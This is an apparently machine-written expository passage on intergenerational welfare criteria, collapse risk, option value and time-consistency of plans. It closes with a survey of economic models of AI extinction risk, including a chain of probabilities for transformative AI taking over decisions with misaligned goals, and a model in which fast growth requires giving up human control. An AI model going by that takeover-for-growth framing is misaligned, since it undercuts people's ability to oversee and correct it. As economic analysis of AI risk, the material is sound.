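With q at 0.95, the planner switches from staying to leaving at a discount factor of about 0.795. At 0.9, leaving is worth 9.1 and staying 6.9. If a generation lasts 30 years, these are the thresholds for different levels of risk:

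| Risk of collapse per generation | The planner leaves if the discount factor is above | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.11% |
| 5% | 0.795 | 0.77% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.34% |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.11% |

At a discount rate of 0.5 percent, the median in the survey by Drupp and his colleagues, the planner sends the tribe to sea if the risk is 5 percent per generation but keeps it on the island if the risk is 1 percent. When the risk is a hundred times smaller, the highest discount rate at which the planner still sends the tribe to sea is only about ten times lower.

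### Criteria that take a longer view

A maximin planner is indifferent between the two plans, because the worst-off generation has a welfare of 0 under both. One generation has 0 if the tribe leaves, and if it stays, the tree is certain to fall eventually and every generation after that has 0. Leximin favours leaving, because the second-worst-off generation then has 1 rather than 0.

The long-run average is also higher for leaving, at 1 against 0 for staying. Under the Chichilnisky criterion, leaving is attractive at lower discount factors too. With the sum normalised as before, a weight γ of 0.2 on the long run is enough to make leaving at once better than staying forever, at every discount factor and for every positive risk.

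Heitzig and colleagues did not test sustainable discounted or rank-discounted utilitarianism, but both also recommend leaving. Under either criterion, the plan of leaving scores β. Every history that ends in collapse scores 0, however many good generations come first, because generations that are better off than the endless future after them get no weight. Over an infinite horizon, any constant risk of collapse makes it certain eventually. Both criteria would therefore put a generation through the crossing even if the tree had only a one-in-a-million chance of falling in each generation, and so would stand for another million generations on average.

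Risk aversion also favours leaving. Heitzig and colleagues find that the effect is strong under some models of risk aversion and slight under others. The simple form of caution from the previous section counts the worse of two possible histories. The tree then has to survive in both, so q² replaces q, and the threshold for leaving falls from 0.795 to 0.72. When humanity's extinction was a risk under every plan, the same caution made the planner care less about the future. Here only staying is risky, so caution makes the planner more willing to sacrifice the next generation for those after it.

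Aversion to inequality between generations can instead favor staying, because staying offers a chance that many generations in a row will be equally well off. The thought experiment has only two levels of welfare, so it does not show how strong this effect can be.

### When the crossing is hard but bearable

Suppose the generation at sea has a welfare of 0.2 instead of 0. This change breaks the tie for a maximin planner, but the planner's choice then depends on how it deals with risk. Heitzig and colleagues did not consider this case, and the following figures come from a new calculation.

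A planner who looks only at the worst-off generation in the worst outcome always leaves, even if the risk to the tree is one in a billion. The worst outcome of staying is a welfare of 0, while leaving guarantees everyone at least 0.2.

Now suppose the planner maximizes the expected minimum, over a horizon of H generations including the present one. If the tribe leaves, the minimum is 0.2. If it stays, the minimum is 1 as long as the tree survives to the end of the horizon and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of survival, q to the power H − 1. With q at 0.95, the results are:

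| Horizon in generations | Chance of collapse if the tribe stays | Expected minimum, staying | Expected minimum, leaving | Expected average welfare, staying | Expected average welfare, leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 80% | 0.204 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 33 | 81% | 0.194 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

The maximin planner keeps the tribe on the island for any horizon up to 32 generations. A planner who cares about average welfare would leave for any horizon of 7 generations or more. At 32 generations, the maximin planner accepts an 80 percent chance of permanent loss to spare one generation a hard life. Maximizing the lowest expected utility gives the same result, because if the tribe stays, the last generation has the lowest expected utility, which also equals the probability that the tree survives.

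The planner accepts so much risk because the minimum doesn't depend on how many generations live at that level. A single generation at sea is certain to lower the minimum to 0.2, while generations living on grass, however many there are, lower it to 0 only if the tree falls.

A fixed horizon may seem arbitrary, so suppose instead that the tribe has the same small chance of dying out in each generation, whatever it decides. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre proposed applying maximin to the people who actually live. Under that rule, staying is better whenever the risk of extinction is above 1.3 percent per generation. Stern's figure for that risk, 0.1 percent a year, comes to about 3 percent per 30-year generation, so the maximin planner would stay, while a utilitarian who used the same figure as a discount rate would leave.

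### Lakes, shelters and trenches

The letters L, T, P and S come from a theory of which states a society can reach or leave, by Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2015), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*. They divide all states into acceptable and unacceptable ones and ask what happens by default, when nobody intervenes, and what people can achieve through management. Their main regions are:

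| Region | What people there can do |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Stay in acceptable states forever without any management |
| Glade | Reach a shelter without leaving acceptable states |
| Lake | Stay in acceptable states through constant management, or reach a shelter by passing through unacceptable ones |
| Backwater | Stay in acceptable states through constant management, with no way to reach a shelter |
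| Trench | Never reach an acceptable state again |

The first four regions together correspond to the viability kernel, so under viability theory alone, a shelter and a backwater would be equally good. But if a government falls or a machine fails, people in a shelter remain in acceptable states, while people in a backwater may not.

People in a lake have to choose between never leaving acceptable states and eventually becoming safe. The tribe faces the same dilemma, except that its management can't fully protect the tree. Heitzig, Kittel and their co-authors illustrate a lake with a field where two plants compete and each changes the soil to suit itself. Farmers can live off the less productive plant if they restrict their harvests forever. Or they can protect the more productive plant until it takes over, but harvests will be too low during the transition because the soil will suit neither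 plant.

Whether a state is a lake depends partly on what people count as acceptable. Lowering the minimum acceptable harvest in this example from 0.65 to 0.45 turns the lake into a second shelter. The farmers can then stop managing the field and still have acceptable harvests, although they would have to go through a bad period to reach the better plant.

*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) applies the theory to a small model of the world economy and climate. The model has three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and accumulated knowledge about renewable energy. A state is acceptable if carbon stays below a climate limit and yearly output stays above its level in 2000, about 40 trillion dollars. Governments can slow economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper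 relative to fossil fuels, or do both.

In this model, the world of about 2015 is in a lake. If governments promote renewables, these eventually become cheap enough to keep the economy within both limits without further help, but the world has to break one of the limits first. If governments restrain growth instead, they can respect both limits forever, but the economy keeps running on fossil fuels and climate damage cancels the remaining growth. By the model's equations, output could settle at about 44 trillion dollars a year, compared with 70 trillion in 2015.

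In the lake, governments also lose one of the two options if they take too long to choose. Kittel and colleagues kept the model simple and had to guess some of its numbers, such as how quickly knowledge about renewables is lost. The model is therefore better evidence that such a dilemma is possible than that the world was actually in one.

### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies

In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) study a Markov decision process in which a society, unlike the tribe that loses its tree, can recover from a collapse. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, people can put high pressure on it, which earns more but may cause a collapse, or low pressure, which earns less but carries no risk. In the degraded state, they earn nothing, and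 the environment can recover only under low pressure.

They compare a risky policy, under which people use high pressure whenever the environment is prosperous, with a cautious policy of always using low pressure. The value of a state is the normalised sum of expected discounted rewards from that state onwards. They define three standards:

- A policy is *optimal* if no other policy gives any state a higher value.
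- It is *sustainable* if every state that the society eventually visits has at least some minimum value, which the planner chooses.
- It is *safe* if the society eventually visits only the prosperous state.

The cautious policy is always safe and the risky policy never is. Otherwise any combination is possible, so all eight combinations of the three standards occur, even without discounting. For example, let high pressure earn 1 and low pressure 0.5, and let a degraded environment have a 20 percent chance of recovery each period. With a 5 percent risk of collapse, the environment is prosperous four fifths of the time under the risky policy. People then earn 1 unless it collapses, so the policy has a value of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Four cases cover all eight combinations:

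| Risk of collapse | Minimum acceptable value | Value of risky policy | Risky policy is | Cautious policy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.76 | Optimal and sustainable | Sustainable and safe |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.40 | Sustainable only | Optimal, sustainable and safe |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.60 | Optimal only | Safe only |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.40 | None of the three | Optimal and safe |

Removing the discount factor therefore doesn't remove the conflicts. A patient planner may still accept occasional collapses in return for higher earnings in between.

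In the first case, the risky policy counts as sustainable although people earn nothing a fifth of the time. The value of a state includes future rewards, so people in a degraded environment count as having enough if recovery is likely. A maximin planner would choose the cautious policy, under which nobody earns less than 0.5. The definition also makes the result depend oddly on patience. With a discount factor of 0.6, the degraded state has a value of only 0.21, and the same policy is no longer sustainable, although its effects on everyone are the same.

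Barfuss and colleagues also varied all their parameters evenly between 0 and 1. The three standards agree about a policy in about 45 percent of the parameter space, but in more than half of that 45 percent, the policy fails all three. The most common disagreement is over a risky policy that is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These shares don't measure how often real planners would face a conflict, since sampling evenly makes a 90 percent yearly risk of collapse as likely as a 1 percent risk.

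For real systems, they use rough estimates of how long collapse and recovery take:

| System | Typical time to collapse | Typical time to recover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 30–50 years | Thousands of years | Near the edge between agreement and conflict |
| Fisheries | 20 years | 50 years | Unclear |
| Farmland | 100 years | 300 years | The risky policy is probably optimal but neither sustainable nor safe |

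If climate collapse would typically come within about 20 years, all three standards favour caution. If it would take 50 years or more, a discounting planner is likely to accept the risk. A slower threat can lead to a worse outcome because a discounting planner has less reason to prevent it.

Barfuss and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the highest welfare among those that are both sustainable and safe. This rule works in the first two cases of the earlier table. In the other two, no policy meets both conditions, because the planner has set the minimum above what people can earn without risk.

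### The value of waiting to learn

The planners in these models know every probability in advance, so they learn nothing by waiting. For the tribe, Heitzig and colleagues show that a planner who maximizes expected discounted utility never does best by leaving after a fixed delay, although a delay is best under some other criteria. In practice, people may learn more about the storms or the new land by waiting, which can be a reason to put off an irreversible choice.

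Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this argument in 1974. They used the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what a planner can learn by waiting. According to the OECD, this value exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the idea with a model of two periods. Suppose a planner can build on a wild valley now, later or never. Building now yields 1 in the first period and 5 in the second. An untouched valley yields nothing in the first period, and in the second it turns out to be worth either 8 or 0, with equal odds. The planner's options are worth:

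| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 6 |
| Never build | 4 |
| Wait, then decide without new information | 5 |
| Wait, then decide once the valley's value is known | 6.5 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares building now with never building and finds a net present value of 2, so the planner builds. But waiting and learning is worth 6.5. The quasi-option value is the 1.5 that learning adds to waiting. Being able to build later, even without learning anything, adds another 1 compared with never building, which Traeger calls the simple option value. The planner should build now only if

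net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

Here 2 is less than 2.5, so the planner should wait. Investors often use a different measure, also called option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in 1994. It is the planner's gain from being able to wait and learn, which here is 6.5 − 6 = 0.5.

Building now can be best even when quasi-option value is positive. If building now yielded 4 in the first period instead of 1, learning would still add 1.5 to the value of waiting, but building now would be worth 9. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) also points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the planner does. If the tribe could learn about the new land only by sending a boat there, it would learn nothing by waiting.

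For the valley, only building is irreversible, so waiting keeps every option open. The tribe's situation is harder, because it can't undo leaving and may lose its tree if it stays. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same problem for a government, which has a reason to wait if it can't recover a policy's costs and a reason to act sooner if the environmental damage is irreversible.

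To see which reason is stronger for the tribe, let the discount factor be 0.9 and the welfare of the generation at sea be 0 again. Suppose the planner doesn't know whether the risk to the tree is zero or 10 percent per generation and considers both equally likely. If the tribe waits and learns that the risk is zero, it stays forever. If it learns that the risk is 10 percent, it leaves, provided the tree is still standing. The table also shows what happens if the possible risk is higher, if learning takes longer, or if the planner is unsure about the new land instead:

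| What the planner can learn by waiting | Leave now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk is 0 or 10% | 9.10 | 9.19 |
| Whether the risk is 0 or 20% | 9.10 | 8.78 |
| Whether the risk is 0 or 10%, but only after two generations | 9.10 | 8.89 |
| Whether welfare in the new land is 1 or 0.6, with a known risk of 5% | 7.48 | 7.84 |

Waiting is best in the first case, but only by a small margin. It stops being worthwhile if the tree is in more danger in the meantime or if the answer takes another generation to arrive. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar pattern for climate policy, where waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. In a model of AI development, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that postponing a pause for safety research is worthwhile only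 if the later research gives enough extra protection to outweigh the hazards developers face before the pause.

In the last case, the planner is unsure how good the new land is. If the tribe waits and learns that welfare there would be only 0.6, it stays on the island and accepts the risk of collapse. Leaving at once would have locked all later generations into the worse outcome.

Some people think a planner should keep options open for the sake of fairness, even when there is nothing to learn. The climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber described a principle that successive generations should have equal options. Heitzig and colleagues say this seems to favour staying, because the next generation will probably have the same choice, while people at sea or in the new land have no choice left. But they note that if having options means being able to live well, the new land offers more options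 than an island without its tree.

A planner who applies the worst-case rule would leave at once in all four cases in the table. The possibility that the tree might fall before the planner learns anything is enough reason to leave, however valuable the information would be.

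## Whether the planner keeps to its own plan

A planner carries out a long plan one generation at a time and can reconsider the rest at every date. The plan is time-consistent if, at each date, the remaining part is still the best one available. Otherwise the planner will want to change course even though it has learned nothing new. A good plan allows for news, so a tribe that leaves its island because it discovers that its tree is in danger is not being inconsistent.

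Suppose a planner at date 0 decides when to fell a wood. Felling it at date 1 gives a utility of 10, and felling it at date 2 gives 16. The table compares a constant discount factor of 0.7 with hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the present and the next two dates:

| | Fell at date 1 | Fell at date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant factor, seen from date 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Constant factor, seen from date 1 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
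| Hyperbolic, seen from date 0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Hyperbolic, seen from date 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

With a constant discount factor, moving to date 1 divides both figures by 0.7, so waiting still has the higher value. The hyperbolic planner also intends at date 0 to wait, but it fells the wood when date 1 arrives, because the weight of date 2 relative to date 1 has dropped from two thirds to half.

The inconsistency comes from restarting the weights at every date. If the weights represent the chance of surviving an unknown hazard, a planner who reaches date 1 has evidence that the hazard is small. It should then give date 2 a weight of two thirds, which will keep it to its plan. Governments that use falling discount rates face the same problem. Under the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommended for the UK, a project that costs £1 in year 40 and returns £1.0275 in year 41 passes today because the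 rate for that year is 2.5 percent. If officials restart the schedule in year 40, the rate becomes 3 percent and the project fails.

### Why maximin usually keeps to its plan

With a constant discount factor β, the score of a stream is u₀ + βW₁, where W₁ is the score of everything from generation 1 onwards. For a given u₀, a higher W₁ means a higher score at date 0, so the planners at dates 0 and 1 agree on how to continue. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism is time-consistent for the same reason.

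Under maximin, the score is the smaller of u₀ and W₁. On a regular path the two are equal, and each generation leaves stocks with the same maximin value as those it inherited, so the next planner can do no better than continue the plan. In the √k economy, a society with a stock of 4 chooses to consume 1.8 each time it reconsiders the plan.

Off a regular path, a maximin planner may be indifferent between two plans at first and prefer one of them later. In the earlier example of a small workforce, the planner doesn't care at first whether later generations get 2 or 3, but it does once generation 0 is gone. This is a mild problem, because the planner could have chosen 3 from the start without making anyone worse off, as a leximin planner would.

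### Arrow's saw-tooth and Calvo's repair

Maximin becomes inconsistent in a more serious way when people care about their children. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, set out Arrow and Dasgupta's model in full. Whatever people don't consume grows by a factor γ:

kₜ₊₁ = γ(kₜ − cₜ)

Arrow assumed that people care about their next few descendants and gain more from passing on a unit of capital than from consuming it. He proved that the maximin plan is then a saw-tooth like the one in the √k economy. In *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy*, Suga and Udagawa credit Dasgupta with showing that this plan is time-inconsistent.

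In a numerical example, capital doubles each generation, the society starts with 2 units, and generation t's welfare is ln cₜ + 0.8 × ln cₜ₊₁. If every generation consumes 1 unit, the stock stays at 2 and every generation's welfare is zero.

| Generation | Consumption, original plan | Welfare, original plan | Consumption, new plan every generation | Welfare, new plan every generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
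| 0 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.83 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.14 | 1.32 | 0.63 |

Generation 0 saves so that its children, generation 1, can consume 1.33. When generation 1's turn comes, the planner no longer counts generation 0. Generation 2 is now the worst off under the rest of the plan, and the planner can help it by making generation 1 save as well. Generation 0 therefore gives up consumption for a benefit its children never receive, and it ends up worse off than if nobody had saved.

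If the planner makes a new plan every generation, consumption grows by 17 percent each time. The society escapes poverty, but this harms the generation that maximin was supposed to protect. If generation 0 foresaw this and cared only about its own welfare, it would consume 1.11 and let the stock shrink.

Calvo's 1978 criterion avoids this in a poor society, where the planner follows the discounted-utilitarian plan because generation 0 has the lowest discounted sum. When generation 1 takes over, it has the lowest sum among the remaining generations, and the rest of the plan is best for it too. According to the HET Website, Calvo proved that the plan is consistent in the standard growth model but did not prove this in general.

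It is easy to find an exception. Let the discount factor be 0.5, and suppose a society can choose between these streams of utility:

- 1, 2, 2, 2, …
- 1, 3, 1.6, 1.6, …

The lowest discounted sum in the upper stream is 3, for generation 0. In the lower stream it is 3.2, for every generation from 2 onwards, so the planner chooses the lower stream. At date 1, generation 0 drops out, the lowest sum in the upper stream rises to 4, and the planner switches to the upper stream. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, gave a complete solution for maximin when a society's preferences conflict over time. He found that the best plan may or may not be consistent, and that an earlier published result was partly wrong.

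### The mixed and rank-based criteria

*Generations playing a Chichilnisky game* (Asheim and Ekeland, 2014) explains that the Chichilnisky criterion is time-inconsistent because a given year gains weight in the discounted sum as it approaches, while the weight on the long-run limit stays the same. In the √k economy, a build-up of capital scheduled for 200 periods from now barely lowers the discounted sum. When the date arrives, the same build-up lowers the sum much more, so the planner postpones it again.

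A planner using the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion does not keep to its own plan in the forest studied by Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long. With equal weights, a planner who starts with 12,000 units of wood intends to stop the decline at 5,400. But a planner who starts with 9,000 stops at 5,070, so the first planner will lower its target as its stock falls.

The loss from stopping the decline counts for more as the date for stopping it approaches, while the benefit to the minimum stays the same. In a new calculation with the same numbers, a planner that keeps making a new plan lets the forest shrink to about 3,240, only slightly more than the 3,000 that a discounted-utilitarian planner leaves. In a poor society, such a planner keeps raising the minimum for the remaining generations, so growth comes later than it intended.

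Rank-discounting can be inconsistent because people's ranks change when a generation drops out. Let the discount factor be 0.5, let generation 0 have a utility of 2, and consider two plans for the others:

| Plan | Generation 1 | Everyone later | Score at date 0 | Score at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect generation 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| Favour later generations | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

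At date 0, generation 0 comes between generation 1 and the rest in the list, which pushes the rest down and lowers their weight. Once generation 0 drops out, the rest move up and the planner's ranking of the plans reverses. Zuber and Asheim acknowledge this problem, which does not arise in the √k economy or in Solow's. They add that it rules out the usual method of solving planning problems under uncertainty, working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones.

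### How a plan to wait becomes a plan to stay

Inconsistency can do more damage when a choice is irreversible. The tribe in the earlier example can stay on its island and risk losing its only tree, or put one generation through a terrible crossing to reach a safe land. Heitzig and colleagues show that moderate aversion to inequality can make leaving after a fixed delay look best.

They pick two generations at random, with chances that fall by the discount factor, and count the welfare of the worse-off one. Since welfare is either 0 or 1, a history's score is simply the square of its normalised discounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1.5 percent risk to the tree per generation, the expected scores are:

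| Policy | Expected score | Chance that the tree falls before the tribe leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.828 | 0% |
| Wait five generations, then leave | 0.837 | 7% |
| Stay with probability 0.83 in every generation | 0.833 | 7% |
| Never leave | 0.822 | 100% |

The best fixed plan is to wait five generations. But if the tree is still standing then, the planner is in the same situation as at the start, so waiting another five generations again looks best. The tribe therefore never leaves, which is the worst of the four policies. The scores differ only slightly, but the chance of ending up on grass forever rises from 7 percent to 100 percent.

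Heitzig and colleagues call a policy time-consistent only if it is the same in every generation. The best such policy is to stay with a probability of about 0.83 and otherwise leave. It delays leaving by about five generations on average, without a fixed date.

The policy still requires some discipline, because every generation has a reason to ignore a draw to leave. If the planner stays this once and later generations follow the policy, the expected score is 0.834, compared with 0.828 for leaving. A new calculation suggests that this reason disappears only if the tribe stays with a probability of about 0.97. The expected score is then 0.828, no better than leaving at once, and the tree has about a 30 percent chance of falling before the tribe leaves.

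Preferences other than aversion to inequality can also cause endless delay. Suppose a planner prefers whichever plan is more likely than not to turn out better. Leaving one generation later turns out better whenever the tree survives the extra generation, so this planner always waits if the tree's chance of surviving is better than even. A planner that likes risk can also delay endlessly. In one of Heitzig and colleagues' examples, such a planner intends to stay six more times before leaving.

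### When each generation decides for itself

A single planner at least knows what it will want later. Heitzig and colleagues also treat the generations as separate players, each of which cares about the whole future but can't control its successors. For this case, the researchers use their combined score for risk, inequality and unfairness, with a 5 percent risk to the tree and a discount factor of 0.805.

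A generation that expects the next one to leave prefers to stay, because the tree will probably last that long. If it expects the next generation to stay and the one after that to leave, it prefers to leave itself. This produces at least three equilibria, in which no generation can do better by changing its own choice:

| What people expect | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered generations stay, odd-numbered ones leave | Generation 0 stays, and generation 1 leaves if the tree still stands | 0.43 |
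| Even-numbered generations leave, odd-numbered ones stay | Generation 0 leaves | 0.42 |
| Every generation stays with a probability of 83.7% | The date of departure depends on chance | 0.40 |

All three are consistent with everyone being rational, so generation 0 can't predict what its successors will do just from knowing they are rational. It may stay because it trusts the next generation to go, and the next generation may stay for the same reason.

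Heitzig and colleagues also sketch a theory of responsibility in which a generation can't rely on such hopes. It has to assume the worst about its successors' choices and is responsible for any harm it could then have prevented. If the harm to avoid is permanent collapse, every generation is fully responsible for leaving. This settles the question, but only by treating collapse as the outcome that matters and the suffering at sea as acceptable.

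In Asheim and Ekeland's game between generations with Chichilnisky preferences, expectations can also lead a fairly rich society to preserve its capital. Everyone expects that if one generation let the stock fall slightly, its successors would run it down to the discounted-utilitarian level, which would lower the long-run limit. Such expectations do not make a poor society save more.

### Remedies and their costs

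A planner can continue to count the welfare of past generations. In the saw-tooth example, abandoning the plan at date 1 would lower generation 0's welfare from 0.05 to −0.20, so a planner who still counted generation 0 would keep to the plan. The rank-discounting planner would also keep to its plan. For the tribe, the planner would also have to keep discounting from the original date.

Counting past generations has two drawbacks. First, two societies with the same stocks and the same prospects may have to act differently because of what happened to people long dead. Second, if some past generation was poorer than anyone alive or to come, no plan can change the minimum, so maximin ranks all future plans as equal. The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion then reduces to plain discounting and no longer protects the forest.

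A planner can instead consider only policies that it would still follow later. Brendon and Ellison (2012), in *Dynamic Rawlsian Policy*, attribute inconsistency to policymakers having different preferences at different dates, and propose that they choose a policy behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing the date at which they will be in charge. This removes the disagreement while they are choosing, but whoever carries out the policy will know the date.

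Woodward's rule, that no generation may expect to be better off than the next, has a similar weakness. Each generation can check it without looking at the past, so the rule doesn't change with time. But Woodward has to assume that all later generations obey it, because a generation that broke it could undo almost anything earlier ones did for the distant future.

The remaining option is to take the decision away from later generations. A constitution, a trust or an AI that cannot revise its goals could hold them to the original plan. This works only if nobody can undo the commitment, so the plan is locked in even if its makers were wrong about the facts.

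If the tribe binds itself to leave after five generations and people then discover that the tree was never in danger, they have to leave anyway, and the score is 0.90 instead of 1. Without the commitment, they would stay whether or not the tree is safe, which is a mistake only if it isn't. With these numbers, binding the tribe is better than endless delay only if the chance that the tree is safe is below about 13 percent. An exemption for new evidence would help, but later generations, who want to put off leaving, would have to judge what counts as evidence.

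Commitment can also impose the original planner's criterion on people who would do better without it. In the saw-tooth example, commitment would protect generation 0 from the plan being broken, but it would hold the society in the same cycle forever, leaving generation 3 with a welfare of 0.14 instead of 0.63.

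## Giving these objectives to an AI

An AI planner might destroy the society it plans for, a danger that the earlier models leave out. Economists have studied whether to take this risk with the tools they use to study saving. In their models, a human planner compares ordinary growth with a future in which AI makes people much richer but may also kill them all, and chooses whichever has the higher expected welfare.

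### How much extinction risk a planner would accept

In a simple model by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The planner decides how many years to go on. Another year is worthwhile as long as

risk per year × v ≤ growth per year

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. Since 1 percent times 6 is less than 10 percent, the planner starts. As people get richer, v rises, because staying alive becomes more valuable relative to consuming a little more. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

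How soon that happens depends on η, the same number as in the Ramsey rule:

| η | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

As consumption grows, utility rises without limit if η is 1 but approaches a ceiling if η is above 1. In Jones's model, Americans are already at six sevenths of that ceiling if η is 2, so they have little more to gain by gambling. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never starts, for any of the three values of η.

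The discount rate makes no difference here. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk come at once and that consumption then stays constant, so discounting scales the gain and the loss equally. He also finds that if AI cures diseases and lengthens lives, a planner may accept large risks even when η is 2 or more, because the utility from extra years of life isn't capped as the utility from consumption is.

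Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, bring timing back in. They consider "transformative" AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and ask four questions about it. Does it arrive? Does it take over the main decisions, so that people can no longer interfere? Are its goals misaligned with human flourishing from the start? If they aren't, will it fail to correct them when circumstances change? Calling the probabilities of a "yes" p₁ to p₄, the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

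p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, this comes to 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner think nobody can estimate them reliably, so they calculate how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate.

In the model, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year if people keep control, because slow human decisions hold back everything else. After a takeover, growth could reach 30 percent a year, about as fast as computing power has grown. The model therefore assumes that explosive growth requires giving up control. If people could have much of that growth while keeping control, the planner would have less reason to gamble on giving it up.

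The next table shows the results for growth of 30 percent. The middle columns give the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction. The last two columns give the number of years that must pass before extinction if extinction is certain.

| Utility discount rate | Acceptable risk, η = 1 | Acceptable risk, η = 1.5 | Years before certain extinction, η = 1 | Years before certain extinction, η = 1.5 |
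|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 267 | 3,567 |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 85 | 613 |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 42 | 196 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 30 | 118 |

Growiec and Prettner prefer the row with a discount rate of 3 percent and η at 1.5. Its two answers, 0.28 percent and 196 years, are equivalent. At that rate, everything after year 196 has only 0.28 percent of the total weight, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now.

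If extinction is certain, a more patient planner always wants it to come later. How much immediate risk it will accept depends on η. With η at 1, patience makes the planner accept more risk, because the gains from fast growth keep accumulating. With η at 1.5, patience mostly makes it more cautious, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway.

The very low figures for η of 1.5 also depend on an assumption about how good life is now. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their tables correspond to present consumption 47,000 times that level. At that point, people already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. In a new calculation, lowering present consumption to 16 times subsistence, which gives Jones's value of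 6, raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Both answers are far above 0.28 percent but below 16 percent, so the assumed level of present consumption can reverse the planner's decision.

### What happens without discounting

Growiec and Prettner treat zero discounting as an easy case, because total utility is infinite if humanity survives forever and finite if it dies out at any date, however late. Certain extinction is therefore an infinite loss of utility, which no amount of growth beforehand can make up for.

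This argument doesn't cover a mere chance of extinction. A 90 percent chance of an infinite total still has an infinite expected value, so the planner can't rank the gamble against safety by comparing totals. The overtaking criterion can rank them, and the ranking again depends on η. With η at 1.5, utility approaches the same ceiling with or without AI, so a planner who refuses any risk eventually comes out ahead. In a new calculation with η at 1 and growth of 30 percent, the planner accepts any risk below 94 percent, so removing the discount rate doesn't guarantee caution.

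The infinite total also requires that nothing else can end human history. If other causes pose a small constant risk of extinction, discounting for that risk makes the loss from AI finite, provided utility has a ceiling.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that keeps rising as consumption grows, perhaps because of pollution or the spread of dangerous technologies. If the risk rises with the logarithm of consumption and the AI does nothing to reduce it, extinction is eventually certain, and a planner with η at 1.5 essentially never accepts the takeover. The result changes if a richer society spends more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face large risks but too poor to spend enough on preventing them. In that case, it may be best to grow faster to get through the dangerous period sooner.

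### Paying to reduce the risk

If AI development can't be stopped, the planner can still pay to make it safer. With η at 1, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Even after that sacrifice, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years at that growth rate. The figure is the most the planner would pay for complete safety. It doesn't measure how much safety a government can actually buy.

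Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In his main example, the risk is 1 percent over a decade and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. When Jones varies his assumptions at random, the best spending rate averages more than 8 percent, and spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile in most cases. Spending nothing can be best if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, so the precise percentages matter less than how often the best rate is well above zero.

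These results don't rely on giving any weight to future generations. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the value that people now alive place on their own lives is high enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley think this is the right basis for government policy. An argument from the enormous number of possible future people would also require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which they think democratic governments cannot impose.

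### What an AI planner would maximize

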